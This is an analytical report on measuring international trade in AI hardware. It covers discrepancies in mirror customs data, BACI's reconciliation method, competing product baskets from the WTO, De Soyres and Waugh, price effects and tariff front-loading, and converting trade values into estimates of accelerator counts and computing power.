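Timing causes larger gaps in monthly data. Each authority records goods when they cross its border, so a shipment that leaves Taiwan on 30 December can appear in US data for January. In December 2024, Taiwan's exports under the three codes were 28% higher than the matching US imports, and in January 2025 they were 28% lower. Over the two months combined, the gap was 4%. Comparing totals over three months or more removes most of this effect.

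Bonded warehouses and free zones, where firms can store or process foreign goods before paying duty, cause longer delays. Under the *general* trade system, a country records goods when they enter such an area. Under the strict form of the *special* system, it records them only when they are released for use in the country. If GPUs spent four months in a bonded warehouse, a country using the general system would record them on arrival, while one using the strict special system would record them four months later, or never if the owner sent them abroad from the warehouse.

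Some trade is missing at the six-digit level because a country keeps it confidential. Gaulier and Zignago note that it is still included in the country's overall total and in its figures for broader product groups. The missing trade can therefore be detected. If a country reports $900 million of imports under heading 8471 and its six-digit lines add up to $700 million, the other $200 million is confidential or unspecified, and some of it could be servers. The partner's export record may show which subheading it belongs to, though the two countries often classify the same goods differently.

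Published figures also change. UN Comtrade revises past data when countries send corrections, and CEPII warns that the latest year in BACI may change significantly because some countries have not reported before its January download. CEPII strongly advises against mixing versions. The method can also change between versions. *January 2026 BACI update* (Cotterlaz, 2026) reports a simpler procedure for removing freight costs, with little effect on the results. An analyst who saves the release number or download date can later tell whether a difference came from trade or from a revision.

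The last source of mismatch is that two countries may report the same year in different editions of the HS, if one of them adopted the newer edition late. UN Comtrade provides data as reported and also converts them to older editions, but some new codes have no exact match among the old ones, so part of the conversion is an estimate. Comparisons are safest with data as reported, from years when both countries used the same edition. This will matter again in 2028, when late adopters of the new edition will still use 2022 codes that their partners have dropped.

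### Investigating a gap that remains

Comparing mirror data is most useful after these corrections have accounted for the ordinary causes of discrepancies. The US–Taiwan figures are a good test case. From December 2023 to April 2024, Taiwan recorded $21.9 billion of exports to the US under the three codes combined, but the US recorded only $13.1 billion of imports from Taiwan. Summing the codes still leaves a gap of $8.8 billion.

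The monthly figures make it possible to test several explanations.

- *Servers.* The two records of 8471.50 nearly match, at $4.9 billion in Taiwan's and $5.0 billion in the US's. The gap comes entirely from 8471.80 and 8473.30, where Taiwan recorded twice as much as the US did.
- *Freight.* It would make the US figure higher than Taiwan's, and the US figure is lower.
- *Late arrival.* Delayed shipments would have raised US imports above Taiwan's exports in the following months. From May 2024 to July 2025, US imports were instead 2.5% lower than Taiwan's exports.
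- *Delivery to Mexico.* Exporters might have named the US as the destination for boards that went to Mexican factories. But Mexico imported only $6.1 billion under the three codes from all countries in those five months, so this can't explain the whole gap unless Mexico recorded the boards under other codes.

Two explanations fit better. US importers may have declared many of the boards under a code outside the three, or declared a country of origin other than Taiwan. If they used another code, US imports from Taiwan under that code should rise by billions of dollars in December 2023 and fall back in May 2024. Sensible codes to check include heading 8542 and subheadings 8471.49, 8517.62 and 8543.70. If they declared another origin, US imports under the three codes from some other country should show the same temporary rise.

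Smuggling can also cause mirror gaps, but large gaps are so common that they are weak evidence of it. Gaulier and Zignago found that at the six-digit level, the two records of a flow differed by more than 100% in over half of cases. Many of those flows were probably small, and small flows can easily have large percentage gaps. But the $8.8 billion gap between US and Taiwanese records, which both come from developed customs systems, shows that large differences in value are not unusual for AI hardware either.

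### How BACI reconciles two reports

BACI's method is purely statistical, with no checks on individual products. As Gaulier and Zignago describe it, the procedure has five main steps.

1. *Match the reports.* For each exporter, importer, six-digit product and year, BACI looks for both countries' records in UN Comtrade. It converts quantities to tonnes where it can.
2. *Remove freight from import values.* A regression estimates the cost of freight from the distance between the countries, whether they share a border or lack a coast, the product's typical price per tonne, and the year.
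3. *Measure the disagreement.* The "reporting distance" between two values is the absolute value of the natural logarithm of their ratio. It is zero when the values are equal and about 0.69 when one is double the other.
4. *Rate each country.* A second regression divides the reporting distances into parts due to the exporter, the importer, the product and the year. Countries whose figures tend to differ from their partners' figures, after allowing for the products they trade, receive a lower reliability score.
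5. *Average the values.* The more reliable country's figure counts for more. If only one country reported the flow, BACI uses that figure alone.

The weights in the last step are those that minimise the expected error of the average. If *V*ₓ is the exporter's value, *V*ₘ the importer's value without freight, and *s*ₓ² and *s*ₘ² the variances of the two countries' reporting errors, then:

reconciled value = *w* × *V*ₓ + (1 − *w*) × *V*ₘ, where *w* = *s*ₘ² / (*s*ₓ² + *s*ₘ²)

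A country's report gets a weight of one quarter in the average if its errors have three times the variance of its partner's errors. The original database had both countries' reports for only 35% of observations, so the averaging affects a minority of flows, though probably most of the large ones.

BACI also adjusts for some of the trade that goes through third countries. It drops re-exports from Hong Kong and the US because their final destination can't be identified. When an exporter gives no destination, BACI assigns the goods, where possible, to partners that recorded more imports than the exporter's data show.

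The freight regression explained 2% or less of the variation in the ratio between import and export records. So freight costs, as far as the regression can estimate them, account for almost none of the disagreement between the records, and the result depends mainly on the averaging.

Averaging works well if both countries use the same code and make independent errors in the value, but it does not work if they disagree about the code. Step 3, applied to the US and Taiwanese records for July 2025, gives reporting distances of 0.84 for 8471.50, 1.51 for 8471.80 and 0.48 for 8473.30, but only 0.03 for the three codes combined. BACI handles each code separately, so it treats a difference in classification as three large errors in value.

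The next table shows the result, in billions of dollars, for two invented sets of weights. BACI itself uses annual data, and this example leaves out freight.

| Subheading | US record | Taiwanese record | Equal weights | 75% weight on the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| 8471.80 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 8473.30 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Total | 12.9 | 13.3 | 13.1 | 13.0 |

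Either set of weights gives a reasonable total, but the averaged split is far from what either authority recorded. With equal weights, BACI would put trade under 8471.50 at $6.4 billion, which is 28% too low if the US classified the goods correctly and 66% too high if Taiwan did. Better reliability scores would not fix this, because they measure how closely a country's values usually match its partners' values, not how accurately its customs officers classify accelerator boards.

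For smaller flows, even the total can be wrong. Suppose Taiwan exports $10 million of boards to a country and records them under 8471.80, while the importer records them under 8473.30, and the two trade nothing else under either code. BACI contains both reports because each code has only one, so the boards are counted as $20 million. Adding the codes together afterwards does not remove the duplicate. Where this matters, the analyst has to go back to UN Comtrade and add up the codes in each country's own record before comparing or averaging the totals.

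## Measuring the growth and direction of AI hardware trade

To measure growth, an analyst has to choose a set of customs codes to add together, called a *code basket*. This choice largely determines the result. Under three well-known baskets, AI-related goods made up 2%, 15% and 23% of trade in 2025.

De Soyres and colleagues use the narrowest definition of AI hardware, made up of the three subheadings for servers, boards and computer parts. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses a much wider definition in its *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2025), with around 100 product lines, from raw silicon and speciality gases to chipmaking machines, processors and finished servers. Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, had a large language model pick lines from the ten-digit US schedule.

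| | De Soyres and colleagues | WTO | Waugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | 3 subheadings | About 100 product lines | 645 US lines |
| Trade covered | World, first half of 2025 | World, first half of 2025 | US imports, all of 2025 |
| Value | $272 billion | $1.92 trillion | $379 billion (probably only part of the basket) |
| Share of goods trade | About 2% | About 15% | 23% |
| Growth | 65% in a year | About 20% in a year | 73% in two years |

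The WTO report also contains conflicting figures. It gives AI goods' share of trade growth as 43% in one passage and 46% in another. In one place it puts their share of world trade at less than a tenth, but its dollar values, $1.92 trillion out of $12.82 trillion, give 15%.

### Why the shares differ so widely

Chips explain most of the gap between the two world baskets. In the second quarter of 2025, the intermediate inputs in the WTO basket, which include chips, made up 10.4% of world trade, compared with 2.9% for finished goods and 1.9% for equipment. De Soyres and colleagues left these chips out because many of them are unrelated to AI, and they also left out laptops (8471.30).

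The wider WTO basket covers more trade than the three subheadings but grew at a slower rate. Trade in the three subheadings grew by about $107 billion in a year, and trade in the WTO basket grew by $310 billion. If the WTO basket includes all three subheadings, they accounted for 14% of its value but about a third of its growth, and the rest of the basket grew by only 14%.

Waugh's share is higher partly because his basket includes electrical, cooling and network equipment, and partly because it measures US imports. The US buys an unusually large share of the world's AI hardware. In July 2025 it imported $24.3 billion of goods under the three subheadings, nearly a tenth of its goods imports in an average month, while the same codes cover only 2% of world trade.

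The $379 billion that Horwich gives for Waugh's basket is too low to cover the whole basket. The US imported more than $3 trillion of goods in 2025, and the basket's 23% share of that is at least $690 billion. Growth of 73% to $379 billion would also be an increase of only about $160 billion, yet Waugh calculates that the AI boom widened the US goods deficit by nearly $200 billion. The figure may cover only computer hardware, which accounts for about half of the basket. The shares and growth rates are consistent with each other, so they are safer to quote.

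### The WTO's revised basket

The WTO appears to have narrowed its basket of AI-enabling goods during 2026. The Guardian Nigeria's *AI investment, Middle East conflict to shape global trade* (2026) reports that the WTO's March estimate of these goods' share of world trade was around 13% in 2023 and nearly 17% by the end of 2025. The Business Times' *WTO lifts goods trade forecast on AI boom but cuts services outlook* (2026) reports that the WTO's October estimate was 14.8% for the first half of 2026, roughly double the level from 2016 to 2023. Joining the two series would make the share appear to have fallen in a period when trade in these goods grew 67%.

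Growth rates for 2024 also differ. The WTO's 2025 report gives 10.7%, but the WTO's chief economist gave 16% in AP's *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%* (2026).

The October figures are enough to estimate the size of the new basket. Let *s* be its share of world trade in the first half of 2025, and *g* the growth in the value of all goods trade over the following year. AI-enabling goods grew 67%, supplied 47% of the growth in trade and ended at 14.8% of the total:

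0.67*s* = 0.47*g* and 1.67*s* = 0.148(1 + *g*), so *s* ≈ 10% and *g* ≈ 14%

The new basket covered about 10% of world trade in the first half of 2025, compared with 15% for the old one. Growth rates from different WTO reports can be combined into one series only if the reports use the same list of products.

### How a language model sorted 18,364 product lines

Waugh wanted to capture everything that goes into building and running AI infrastructure, which is hard to do by hand with ten-digit codes. According to Horwich, the model compared the product description for each of 18,364 lines with information from the North American Industry Classification System, the standard list of industries. It then rated each line's relevance to AI as high, medium or low. The 645 lines rated high, about 3.5% of the total, became the basket.

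The model also wrote an explanation for each decision, so a reader who doubts a decision can look up the reason. Waugh got similar results with different versions of the prompt and with a coarser matching method that used no language model.

These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on the wording of one prompt. However, they test only whether a line is relevant to AI. None measures how much of the trade under that line goes to data centres, even though the basket counts the line's whole value.

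The history of the series is better evidence for the method. Imports with high and low ratings followed nearly identical trends before 2024, and they separated only when spending on data centres rose sharply. If the model had picked industries that always grow fast, the gap would have opened earlier. A recent model may still have learned from its training text which goods boomed alongside AI, and rated them accordingly. Repeating the test with a model trained only on text from before 2024 would help rule this out.

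### The case for and against copper

Refined copper cathodes are the best-known disputed item in the basket. Waugh argues that such goods should be included because a narrow list of semiconductor codes omits them all.

The argument against including a general-purpose good in the basket is that nearly all its growth may have causes other than AI. Suppose copper imports rise from $10 billion to $25 billion, the same 150% increase that the US recorded, and data centres' share rises from 5% to 15%. Data centres' purchases then grow by $3.25 billion, but including copper adds $15 billion to the basket's growth.

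Traders may also have had reason to keep importing copper early even after the US imposed a 50% copper tariff in 2025. That tariff excluded cathodes, according to Thompson Coburn's *Trump Administration Issues Proclamation Imposing 50% Section 232 Tariffs*. But the proclamation required the Commerce Secretary to report on the refined copper market by 30 June 2026, according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Announces 50% Tariff on U.S. Imports of Copper* (2025). A later tariff on cathodes therefore remained possible.

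Waugh's main result probably doesn't depend on copper. He found that computer hardware made up about half of the basket and that hardware imports had at least doubled since 2023. If that was true for 2025 as a whole, hardware supplied about 60% or more of the basket's growth. The other half would then have grown by at most 52%, compared with 3% for goods outside the basket. The case for leaving copper out is stronger in a study of how much computing hardware a country buys, because copper wiring adds no computing power. A study of how data centres affect the trade balance should include copper, ideally weighted by the share that data centres use.

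### When the growth began and where the goods went

In all three baskets, AI-related trade began growing faster around the start of 2024. Until then, it had grown at about the same pace as other trade in the WTO's and Waugh's data, and the three-code imports have more than doubled since. The baskets' agreement is weaker evidence because all three rely on customs data for many of the same computer codes, but it does show that the date doesn't depend on how wide the basket is.

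US import data are also a good guide to the timing of investment in AI hardware. The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook* (2026) cites estimates that imports supply 70% to 90% of the value of computer equipment and AI investment, and less than 2% for construction. Trade data therefore capture much of the spending on a new data centre's servers but very little of the spending on its building.

Estimates of which regions drive the growth seem to differ with the basket used. De Soyres and colleagues found that the US and China drove the growth in imports in 2024. In 2025 US imports accelerated, while China's fell in the second quarter after an early surge. EU imports grew only slightly. But the WTO attributed nearly two-thirds of the growth in AI-related trade in the first half of 2025 to Asia and only about a fifth to North America.

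The difference comes mostly from chips and chipmaking machines, which cross several Asian borders before anyone installs a server. The three-code basket is closer to the finished product, so it better shows where the hardware ends up. By October 2026 the WTO itself gave a similar account. CNA's *WTO hikes 2026 trade growth forecast on AI boom* (2026) quotes it as saying that a few East and Southeast Asian economies supply the goods and North America drives demand.

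### Taiwan, Mexico and Vietnam as suppliers

Taiwan's share of US imports under the three subheadings rose from 27% in January 2023 to 53% in July 2025, according to the Federal Reserve data. In the second quarter of 2025, Taiwan's exports of these goods to the US equalled about 14% of its GDP.

In Waugh's wider basket, Taiwan and Mexico each supply about a quarter of US imports. Mexico is slightly ahead because it also sells electrical, cooling and network equipment, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026). China's share has fallen below 10% and is smaller than Vietnam's or Thailand's. Unlike Mexico's exports, Vietnam's have grown to other countries as well as to the US.

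These shares show where goods come from under customs rules, which can be very different from where firms add the goods' value. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers to the United States* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2026) estimates that only 3% to 7% of the value of a server from Mexico is added there. Most of the rest comes from chips and other parts made in Asia. So if Mexico's server exports grow by $10 billion, the value added in Mexico grows by $300 million to $700 million.

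Published totals for servers from the two countries also conflict. The same blog post puts US imports at $46.9 billion from Mexico and $53.5 billion from Taiwan "for the first seven months", without naming a year. It then says that servers and related hardware made up almost a fifth of the $317 billion of goods that Mexico exported to the US from January to May 2026. Monthly averages help to identify the year:

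| Supplier | Total | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | $53.5 billion | Seven months, no year given | $7.6 billion |
| Mexico | $46.9 billion | Seven months, no year given | $6.7 billion |
| Mexico | About $60 billion | January to May 2026 | About $12 billion |
| Mexico | About $78 billion | January to June 2026 | About $13 billion |

The last row comes from S&P Global's figure of $82.9 billion for Mexico's server exports to all countries, about 94% of which go to the US. This row agrees with the one above it, so the $46.9 billion can hardly be for 2026. That figure fits 2025, because the post says that Mexico's exports more than doubled between the two years. The Taiwanese figure also fits 2025, because US customs recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under 8471.50 in July 2025, not far above the average of $7.6 billion.

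The two seven-month totals therefore almost certainly describe 2025 and should not be compared with totals for 2026. A DataWeb query for monthly imports under 8471.50, by country of origin, would confirm this.

Mexico has probably overtaken Taiwan since then. US imports of processing units came to $143.2 billion in the first half of 2026. If $78 billion of that came from Mexico, Taiwan and all other suppliers together accounted for only about $65 billion. US data could still show Taiwan ahead if importers declare racks from Mexico as Taiwanese.

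### The figures for autumn 2026

The latest monthly figures, for October 2026, use broader categories than any of the baskets. *US goods trade deficit deteriorates further as AI helps to lift imports* (2026) reported that US goods imports reached a record $365.3 billion and that imports of capital goods were 80% higher than a year earlier. Capital goods include aircraft and factory machines as well as computers.

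In the fuller report for September, capital goods imports rose by $11.6 billion from the previous month to $158 billion, mainly because of computers and their accessories, according to WAM's *US trade deficit narrows to US$105 billion in September* (2026). Semiconductor imports fell by $1.2 billion, so chip data alone would have shown a decline in a record month for AI hardware.

US imports were unusually low in October 2025. An economist quoted in CBS News' *U.S. trade gap shrinks to lowest level since 2009 as imports fall* attributed the swing in trade to gold and pharmaceuticals and noted that computer imports had risen. The low base therefore inflates the growth in total imports in October 2026, but probably not the 80% growth in capital goods imports.

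Taiwan's finance ministry reported exports of $96.8 billion for October 2026, up 58.9% from a year earlier. Computers, communications and audiovisual products made up $47.6 billion of this, according to NOWnews' *創歷史新高！台灣10月出口首破900億美元 AI需求帶旺電子業* (2026). The US took 31.7% of Taiwan's exports in the first ten months of the year. In October, exports to Southeast Asia grew 83.8%, while exports to the US grew 55.9%.

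Taiwan's exports to the US also show why a single month's growth rate can mislead:

| Taiwan's exports to the US | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Under $13.8 billion | $27.5 billion | More than 100% |
| October | $21.1 billion | About $33 billion | 55.9% |
| Both months | Under $34.9 billion | About $60.5 billion | At least 73% |

Taiwan's year-on-year export growth rate fell by almost half between September and October, although exports rose by more than $5 billion, because September was compared with a weak month in 2025 and October with a strong one. Server shipments dropped sharply in September 2025, according to an economist quoted in The Standard's *Taiwan says exports hit record in September on AI demand* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Taiwan's October exports hit record $61.8 bn, surge 49.7% on AI boom* (2025) reported that shipments of new graphics cards surged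 the next month.

### How much of the growth is price

All these growth rates are in current dollars, so they combine changes in quantity with changes in price. Axios pointed out that Waugh's paper doesn't separate the two. Taiwan's finance ministry named higher export prices as one reason for the October record.

Memory prices affect the recorded value of servers as well as chips. A server that costs $300,000, including $45,000 of memory, would cost $390,000, or 30% more, if the price of memory tripled and the maker passed on the full increase. A country that imported 10,000 of these servers at the old price one year and 12,000 at the new price the next would record a 56% rise in value, from $3 billion to $4.68 billion, although the number of servers rose by only 20%.

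South Korea's chip exports suggest that this effect was large in 2026. They rose 259% in the year to October, to $56.4 billion, according to WAM's *Korea's exports hit US$115.3 billion in October* (2026). New chip factories take years to build, so output can't have grown nearly that fast. Even if the number of chips rose by 30%, the average price must have reached about 2.8 times its earlier level. A shift towards HBM, which costs more than ordinary memory, could explain part of that increase, but higher prices for the same chips probably explain a large part.

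A rough calculation for world trade points the same way. The WTO reported that the volume of goods trade grew 3.5% in the first half of 2026, while the estimate above puts growth in value at about 14%. AI-enabling goods made up about 10% of trade in the earlier period. If the volume of all other trade had stayed the same, the volume of AI-enabling goods would have had to grow by about 35% to produce the total:

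0.10 × 35% + 0.90 × 0% = 3.5%

The estimated 35% growth in volume is about half of the 67% growth in value. Each percentage point by which other trade shrank would add about nine points to that estimate, so other trade would have had to shrink by nearly 4% for the whole 67% to be volume. A general decline of that size is unlikely because, although oil exports fell, world container traffic rose 3.9% in the first seven months of the year.

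Buyers can get more computing power for their money even when prices rise. If a new accelerator costs 50% more than the old one and is twice as fast, the same spending buys a third more computing power. A volume index counts this change as a higher price or as more quantity, depending on how statisticians adjust for quality. Trade values can overstate the growth in computing power when scarce memory raises prices, and understate it when a faster generation arrives.

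### Purchases brought forward before tariffs

Early purchases affect the timing of recorded trade more than its total over several years. De Soyres and colleagues attributed part of the surge in imports in the first quarter of 2025 to firms buying ahead of expected US tariffs, but did not estimate the size of that part. If a tenth of the $272 billion was early buying, growth without it would have been 49% instead of 65%.

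The WTO has changed its account of what North American firms bought early. In October 2025, it said that precious metals made up about a third of the jump in imports and that electronics and chemicals made up most of the rest. By March 2026, it described the jump as mostly gold and pharmaceuticals.

Imports after the surge partly show how much of it was early buying. Firms that have stocked up should buy less afterwards, and in one model the WTO cites, they need about five months to return inventories to normal. Early buying in the first quarter of 2025 should therefore have caused a dip in imports until about August. Instead, world imports under the three subheadings stayed level at their new high through July. Either early buying of AI hardware was modest, or underlying demand grew fast enough to offset the dip.

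The cost of holding stock also limits how early a firm will buy. The WTO cites estimates that this cost is 16% to 20% of the stock's value a year, so avoiding a 10% tariff justifies buying at most six to seven and a half months early. The limit is lower for accelerators, which lose value when a new generation comes out. Firms also had less reason to buy early once the US exempted much of this hardware. Waugh found that 69% of AI-related imports by value were on at least one exemption list, and that AI-related imports faced an average tariff of 4.5% at the end of 2025, compared with 12.1% for other goods.

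Early purchases raise measured growth for the first quarter of 2025 and lower it for the first quarter of 2026, which is compared with an inflated base. Comparing the first quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2024 avoids that base. Stored boards also add no computing power until someone installs them, and customs data don't record when that happens.

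## Estimating numbers of accelerators from trade values

Trade values show how much a country spends on AI hardware, but many questions concern the hardware itself: how many accelerators arrived, and how much computing power they provide. The quantity column in customs data rarely answers these questions, because it counts servers, trays or boards and not the processors in them. Analysts therefore start from the value:

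accelerators = trade value × AI share ÷ server price per accelerator

computing power = accelerators × performance per accelerator

| Term | Meaning | Where a value can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Trade value | Declared value of the flow, without double counting | Import records for 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 combined |
| AI share | Fraction of that value that is AI servers | Growth since before the boom, company revenue, unit values |
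| Server price per accelerator | Price of a complete server divided by the accelerators in it | Analysts' estimates, reported purchases |
| Performance per accelerator | Speed on a stated measure | Makers' specifications, test results |

The price used to convert a trade value into a number of accelerators has to cover the same goods as the trade value. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs cost about $270,000, including $195,000 for the GPUs. At those prices, dividing the value of complete servers by the price of the GPUs alone would overstate the number of GPUs by 38%.

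### Finding the AI share

Importers don't normally declare whether a server is for AI work, so analysts have to estimate the AI share. One method is to use trade from before the AI boom as the baseline for ordinary computers. In the Federal Reserve data, US imports under the three subheadings rose from $4.9 billion in January 2023 to $24.3 billion in July 2025. If ordinary trade stayed at $4.9 billion, AI hardware made up about 80% of the July 2025 total. That estimate is probably too high, because trade in ordinary servers and parts has likely grown too.

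Another method starts from Nvidia's accounts. Epoch AI puts the company's "compute" revenue, which covers accelerators and related hardware but not networking, at $111.0 billion from February to October 2025, or $12.3 billion a month. The US received about 72% of the world's new AI computing power that year, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's figures. Adding 38% for the rest of the server gives:

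$12.3 billion × 0.72 × 1.38 = $12.2 billion a month

That is half of the US imports recorded in July 2025. This share is probably too low because it leaves out accelerators designed by Google, Amazon and AMD. A reasonable range for US imports is therefore 50% to 80%, with 65% as a middle value. Other countries need their own estimates because few of them buy as much AI hardware relative to ordinary computers.

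### A worked example with $1 billion of imports

Suppose the US imports $1 billion of goods under the three subheadings in a month of 2026, and all the AI hardware among them is GB300 NVL72 racks, with 72 GPUs each. In 2026, Epoch AI compiled price estimates that include $3 million per rack, from HSBC analysts, and $3.7 million to $4 million, which Apple reportedly paid. The table uses prices of $3 million, $3.5 million and $4 million per rack, and each cell shows the resulting number of GPUs.

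| AI share | $3 million per rack ($41,700 per GPU) | $3.5 million per rack ($48,600 per GPU) | $4 million per rack ($55,600 per GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12,000 | 10,300 | 9,000 |
| 65% | 15,600 | 13,400 | 11,700 |
| 80% | 19,200 | 16,500 | 14,400 |

The middle estimate is $1 billion × 0.65 ÷ $48,600, or about 13,400 GPUs. The highest share is 1.6 times the lowest, and the highest price is 1.33 times the lowest. These ratios multiply, so the highest estimate is 2.1 times the lowest. In this example, knowing the exact share would narrow the range more than knowing the exact price would, to 1.33-fold rather than 1.6-fold.

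The two inputs are unlikely to both be at their extremes in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the analyst can put each input's range on a log scale and combine the two by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives a narrower range of about 10,200 to 17,600 GPUs.

The rack prices may already be out of date, because memory became much more expensive in 2026. If a rack now costs $5 million, the middle estimate falls to about 9,400 GPUs.

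The price used in an estimate also has to match the models being traded. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) quotes press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 GPUs, between 2023 and November 2025. That is about $33,800 per GPU. Dividing by the 2026 price of $48,600 would give only 94,600 GPUs, about 30% too few, probably because many of Megaspeed's GPUs were older, cheaper models.

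### From accelerators to computing power

The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a common unit of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak speed for 8-bit operations, without sparsity, by that of an H100. A GPU in a GB300 rack can perform about 5,000 trillion such operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100, so it counts as about 2.5 H100e. The 13,400 GPUs in the example therefore provide about 33,000 H100e, within a range of 22,500 to 48,000.

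The assumption that everything is a GB300 matters even more. The next table uses Epoch's price and performance figures to show how much computing power $1 million buys.

| Hardware | Price | H100e | H100e per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 rack, 72 GPUs | $3.5 million | 180 | 51 |
| H100 server, 8 GPUs | $270,000 | 8 | 30 |
| H20, a GPU that Nvidia slowed down for sale in China | $12,000 | 0.15 | 12 |
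| Google's TPU v7, without the server | $12,000 | 2.3 | 192 |

The TPU's advantage is somewhat exaggerated because its price is what Google pays Broadcom for the module alone. Even so, the same import value can represent very different amounts of computing power. If the AI hardware in the $1 billion example were H100 servers, the estimate would rise from 13,400 accelerators to 19,300, but the computing power would fall from 33,000 H100e to 19,300 H100e. When an analyst doesn't know which products a flow contains, the product mix can easily be the largest source of error.

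The choice of performance measure also affects the result. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports an Epoch AI estimate based on how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents. This depends on memory and communication between chips as well as peak speed. By this measure, a GB300 GPU equals eight H200s, although its peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high. The world's stock of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026 by this measure, but 2.6-fold by peak 8-bit speed. The agent measure is calculated, and real performance can be lower. In a test with the model Kimi K3, GB300 hardware achieved about half of the predicted throughput.

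### Unit values as a filter

Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that HS codes alone cannot separate AI servers from cheap laptops. Unit values often distinguish them, because a GB300 rack costs thousands of times as much as an ordinary computer. In records of single shipments under 8471.50, an analyst might treat items worth more than $100,000 as AI servers and items worth less than $5,000 as ordinary computers, then examine the rest individually.

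A simple threshold works less well on monthly totals because they mix many shipments. One rack worth $3.5 million and 5,000 desktop computers worth $700 each average about $1,400 per item, so the record appears to show slightly expensive desktops.

Value per kilogram can give an estimate of the AI share in such a total. Let *a* be the value per kilogram of AI servers, *b* that of the ordinary goods, and *m* the average in the record. Then:

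AI share of value = *a*(*m* − *b*) ÷ *m*(*a* − *b*)

Suppose that a $3.5 million rack weighs 1,500 kilograms, so *a* is about $2,300 per kilogram, and that ordinary computers are worth $100 per kilogram (*b*). If the record averages $500 per kilogram, AI servers make up 84% of the value but only 18% of the weight. Doubling *b* to $200 lowers the AI share of the value to 66%. An analyst can estimate *b* from the same country's imports before the boom, adjusted for price changes since then.

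Value per kilogram changes much less than value per item when a rack crosses the border as 18 separate trays rather than as one unit. Value per item can also give the wrong number of GPUs, because an item worth about $195,000 could be a GB300 tray with four GPUs or a baseboard with eight H100s.

The average value per chip can rise because prices rise, even if the mix of goods stays the same. China exported 32.7 billion chips worth $45 billion in September 2026, according to *Çin’in çip ihracatında dikkat çeken artış!* (2026) in the Turkish newspaper Sabah. The quantity was 1% higher than a year earlier and the value 136% higher, so the average price rose from about $0.59 to $1.38. More expensive memory is a more likely cause than exports of accelerators. *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion* (James, 2026) linked the rise in export value in the first half of the year to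 memory prices. A fixed price threshold that worked in 2025 could therefore misclassify ordinary goods in 2026.

The filter doesn't work when a record has no quantity or weight. The estimated quantities in UN Comtrade's standard tables don't solve this problem, because if an estimate assumes a typical unit value, dividing the trade value by that estimate returns the assumed unit value.

*Transfer prices*, the prices that branches of one company charge each other, can also distort estimates. Customs authorities generally accept a price between related firms only if the relationship did not influence it, but the price may still be well below what the final buyer pays. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 GPU costs about $6,400 to produce, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a selling price of $30,000 to $40,000. If a firm declared B200s at production cost, $1 billion would represent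 about 156,000 GPUs, rather than the 29,000 it would represent at a selling price of $35,000. A filter that excluded GPUs declared at less than $10,000 each would miss all of these B200s.

### Checks against Nvidia's accounts

Epoch uses a similar formula to estimate Nvidia's sales, with company revenue in place of trade value. It splits compute revenue among GPU models, then divides each share by an estimated price. Huang's public statements provide a check on the result. The table shows cumulative shipments of Nvidia's two main GPU generations through October 2025, excluding versions made for China.

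| Generation | Epoch's estimate | Huang's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |

Estimates from trade data are unlikely to be this accurate, because customs codes group AI servers with ordinary computers. Nvidia's compute revenue includes very little besides AI hardware, and the company describes its product mix every quarter.

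Nvidia's revenue can also show when a trade estimate is too high. De Soyres and colleagues measured $272 billion of world trade under the three subheadings in the first half of 2025. At the middle share of 65%, $177 billion of that would be AI hardware. Nvidia's compute revenue averaged $74 billion per six months that year, and adding 38% for the rest of the server gives $102 billion, which is $75 billion less than the trade estimate. Hardware from other designers can't make up the difference, since Google, one of the largest, spent only about $12 billion on its TPUs in all of 2025.

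AI must therefore account for a smaller share of world trade, perhaps 40%, than of US imports. Other countries buy relatively more ordinary computers, and world totals count some boards and trays twice when they cross several borders.

Comparing customs data with Nvidia's revenue works for the world but not for single countries. Nvidia reports revenue by the customer's billing location, not by where the goods go, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. If a company billed in Singapore buys $1 billion of servers for a data centre in Malaysia, Nvidia can report the $1 billion under Singapore while Malaysian customs records the import. Nvidia also sells many GPUs through server makers and distributors, as Epoch AI notes, so the direct customer may not be in the same country as the final user. A mismatch between Nvidia's country figures and customs data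 is therefore normal and doesn't suggest that either is wrong.

### Checks against TSMC's packaging

TSMC joins most leading accelerators to their memory with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Its output limits how many accelerators can exist:

accelerators = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × share that work

In an invented example, TSMC processes 50,000 packaging wafers in a quarter, each with 16 accelerators, and 95% of the accelerators work. That gives 760,000 working accelerators. If larger processors reduce the number per wafer to 14, the total falls to 665,000. An estimate from trade data that implies a million new accelerators from the same wafers must be too high.

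Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a check that compares the components its sales estimates would require with outside estimates of supply. The data cover packaging, HBM and advanced processor wafers for each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

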